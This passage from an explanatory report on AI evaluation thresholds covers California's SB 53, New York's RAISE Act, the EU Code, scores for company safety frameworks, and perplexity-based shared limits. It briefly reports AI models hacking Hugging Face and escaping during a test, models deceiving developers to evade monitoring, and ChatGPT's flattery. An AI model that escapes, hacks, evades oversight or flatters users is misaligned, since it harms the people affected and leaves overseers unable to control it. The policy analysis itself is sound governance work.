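The hash reveals nothing useful about the question, and the random number stops anyone from guessing a question and checking whether it's on the list. After the decision, the holder can release a question with its number, and anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches, the question has not changed since before the test.

The holder can release only part of the test. Suppose the test has 500 questions, and an auditor picks 50 at random to make public. If 50 of the 500 were faulty, for example because no model could fail them, the chance that the auditor would pick none of them is about 0.4%. The holder then has to write 50 new questions to replace the published ones.

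Fingerprints don't prevent every kind of cheating. They don't show whether the developer saw the questions beforehand or whether the answers were scored correctly. A company could also publish fingerprints for ten different tests and later reveal only the one its model passed, so the public record must state in advance which fingerprint belongs to which release.

For some dangers, even old questions have to stay secret. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may itself contain information that would help them. Only people with permission to read the questions can then audit the test, and everyone else has to rely on their judgement.

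## Laws and outside reviews that hold companies to their thresholds

Until 2026, an AI company that ignored or rewrote one of its own thresholds risked little more than criticism. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework. The European Union has its own rules, and New York's rules take effect in January 2027. Under all three, the company still chooses most of its thresholds, so its legal duty depends heavily on what it wrote down.

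### California: choose the rules, then follow them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds, require them to be numerical, or oblige anyone to pause.

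When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries.

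A company may not make a materially misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

One accusation under the law is that OpenAI released models without assigning them risk tiers, which a program could check. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three releases since then, including Astra, came without tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group,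 alleges at least three violations. OpenAI assessed these models under the *Preparedness Framework* instead and says it is confident that it complies, but the Midas Project points out that the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, although the law calls for a public summary of the results. A program could search each system card for the four tiers in seconds, but it could not decide whether an assessment under another framework is an acceptable substitute.

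SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions help explain the gap. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most kinds of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without such harm, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

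The Attorney General opened a formal investigation of the break-in that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement refers to California's laws in general, so the case may not rest on SB 53. As of early December, no regulator appears to have fined an AI company for breaking its own framework.

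### New York and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws that New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for a repeat offence. It also creates an office to oversee large developers, so the state should have staff whose job includes comparing frameworks with what companies do, a job most medical journals never gave anyone.

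The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the gate itself in more detail than SB 53 does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the chapter into a sample policy. Under this policy, the company defines tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. It then adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

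A model reaches one of METR's sample hacking tiers when it can succeed half the time on challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. A program could apply that threshold once someone had timed experts on the challenges. METR concedes that it doesn't explain how to measure some of its other sample tiers, and that the safeguards it lists may not be enough.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
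|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Thresholds | Company describes how it defines them | Similar to California | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached |
| Decision to release | Company follows its own framework | Similar to California | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable by criteria it set beforehand |
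| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires companies to publish their disclosures, while the EU has them report directly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. European regulators can therefore see material that a company would not publish, but outsiders will find it hard to tell how closely the regulators examined it.

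### One changed threshold

Suppose a company promises in its framework to add stronger safeguards before it releases any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. On 1 March, a new model solves 55. On 3 March the company raises the threshold to 60, and on 5 March it releases the model with the old safeguards.

In California, the company has probably followed its framework, because the model was below the threshold in force on the day of release. If the change was a "material modification", the company must publish the new framework and a justification by 2 April, four weeks after the release. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law does not define the term. The summary of the test results is due with the model, so on 5 March readers might see a score of 55 when the last published threshold was 50. The law's only standard for the justification is that it must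 not be misleading. If the company claimed that it had raised the threshold because the tasks were too easy, but its emails showed that it only wanted to release the model, the Attorney General would have grounds to sue.

New York's law should work much the same way. A company that had signed the EU Code would have to send its new framework to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, within five business days, with a changelog entry on what changed and why. It would also have to explain why the risk was still acceptable with the higher threshold. The regulator could reject that explanation, whereas California's law mainly leaves the judgment to readers.

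None of the three regimes prohibits a company from changing a threshold after seeing the score. SB 53 also does not require the company to disclose that it had seen the score, which is the most important fact about the change. A rule could require the company to record the date of the change, the scores it already had, and the verdict under both the old and new thresholds. A program could check that all three were recorded.

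xAI has already tested the duty to give reasons, because it dropped its two numerical limits in June without explaining why. Removing the only two pass marks looks like a material modification. If so, xAI owed the public a justification within 30 days.

A fine deters a company only if it outweighs what the company gains by breaking the rule. Let *q* be the chance of being caught, *F* the fine, *R* the other costs of being caught, such as lost customers, and *G* the gain. Breaking the rule does not pay if

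$$q(F + R) > G$$

Suppose that ignoring a threshold saves a company $100 million in delays and that it has a 50% chance of being caught. Under California's SB 53, the fine is $1 million, so the other costs of being caught would have to exceed $199 million for ignoring the threshold to lose money on average. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which would be enough on its own. SB 53 therefore depends mostly on the embarrassment that a public finding would cause.

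### What twelve companies had promised

A law that makes companies keep their promises achieves little if the promises are vague. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

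Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to scientific difficulty.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
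| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not already on their lists. Their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories, such as hacking and biological weapons, and include no process for finding new ones. A framework like that would not have caught ChatGPT's flattery. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because words like "severe" were not tied to measurable conditions.

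Some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues note that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making a sensible revision or backing away from a commitment. SB 53 and the EU Code both address this problem, but neither can ensure that a company's reasons are informative. Anthropic, for example, gave a one-line explanation for rewriting its weapons threshold.

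The scores need some caution because most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had earlier helped develop the scheme behind the criteria. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involved judgement, and they assessed only written commitments, so a company could gain points for a promise it never kept. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The near-zero scores are more reliable, since anyone can check whether a document mentions a process at all. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their frameworks.

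Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for their most important decisions, such as pausing development. This is the most important finding for the new laws, because a prosecutor cannot prove that a company broke its commitments if it only said it might consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

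### Who does the verifying?

SB 53 makes companies describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends the law's general approach. It argues that companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. This also produces information for better laws later, which is useful because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could be dangerous.

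The means of checking companies' claims are less developed. The report recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test those claims. It also calls for enough information about serious incidents to reach the government, and for a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. It includes how detailed frameworks should be among the decisions California has to make early. For gates, that decision may matter more than the size of the fine, because an assessor needs a definite rule to compare with the record.

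Karnofsky complains that few qualified reviewers are independent of the companies they would review, and the later careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report support his complaint. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves do not discredit the report, and the state needs people who understand the subject.

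In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. An evaluator present on 3 March in the earlier example would know that the company had seen the score of 55 before it moved the threshold, which no reader of the published framework could prove.

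Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. When METR investigated Anthropic's research speed, close access let it see the evidence, but it could not publish much of it. An evaluator that the company can send away also has less power than one with a legal right to stay, which is a good argument for putting this principle into law.

### A common limit

OpenAI wants companies to agree on shared thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by the company on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would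 depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold lies, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

OpenAI has suggested a metric and part of a decision rule for an evaluation gate, but no threshold. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, but it is fair to say that no limits bind anyone today.

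The metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A lower score means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of training, and that developers could use the measure to compare models and set shared standards. He also published some of OpenAI's scores, which are listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

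| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity has advantages as a metric for a gate. A program can compute it, the result is precise, and developers can measure it before they have trained the model to hold conversations or use tools. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric "to track and create limits around" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity also reflects gains from more efficient training, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

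But Mowshowitz points out that a perplexity gate covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's perplexity scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable because OpenAI trained them to reason. Under a perplexity gate, they would have counted as nearly the same model. If a limit applied only to perplexity, developers would also have a reason to put more effort into the later stages, where the gate would not measure the gains.

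Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it doesn't reflect a difference in ability. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in characters would fix this particular problem.

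Choosing the file is harder. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and a rival's model might do worse only because it was less suited to OpenAI's coding style. For a shared gate, an outsider would have to keep the text secret and run the test, because developers who want to stay under a limit would have a strong incentive to report a worse score than their model's true one.

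Even a perfect measurement would not show where to set the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The table shows which abilities appeared at each score only after the fact, and a regulator can't use it to determine whether 0.70 is safe.

### Do common thresholds remove the reason to bend them?

The main argument for shared thresholds is that competition pushes companies to loosen their own. Anthropic dropped its pause partly because rivals would have continued, and OpenAI's framework lets it relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If everyone faced the same limit, neither company would need to make such exceptions. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and a common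 rule would spread that burden across companies.

This argument is persuasive, but it addresses only half of the problem. Suppose that holding a model back for three months costs a company $100 million if its rivals wait too, and $1 billion if they don't. A shared rule reduces the cost of waiting by $900 million for a company that wants to be careful. But a company that secretly breaks the rule while its rivals wait might win that $900 million in business from them. With an even chance of being caught, the EU's $600 million fine would no longer be enough by itself to deter it. Common thresholds therefore make good verification more important, and they help only among the companies and countries that take part.

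In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against requiring companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, or else halt development, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and that companies would carry on as before with official approval. Waiting until deployment to stop a dangerous model may also be too late.

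OpenAI's requirement to show sufficient safeguards at each step faces the same objection. Letting the limits evolve helps keep the numbers current, but it doesn't give auditors a standard to apply. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and companies the state's law covers, and must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law applies. Legislators could treat a safety threshold the same way, with the number in a regulation that experts review on a fixed schedule.

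The other objection is that a legal duty to follow one's own thresholds encourages companies to write vague ones. A company that promises "an overall judgment" instead of a 50% limit can hardly break the law. xAI made this kind of switch during SB 53's first year, though its move to a new honesty test could explain the change equally well. Still, the incentive is real, and the wording Stelling and colleagues found suggests that companies liked to leave themselves discretion even before the law applied. The EU Code's requirement that tiers be measurable is the more direct remedy, provided regulators reject tiers that nobody could measure.

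Lawmakers could also choose rules that need very little science. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a hash of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety tests. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. A program could check the hash and the dates without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the model was. People would still have to judge whether a model was capable enough for the rule to apply, and a company could wait out the period without testing very much. The rule would cover models that a company never releases, which most gates miss. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the models escaped during a test.
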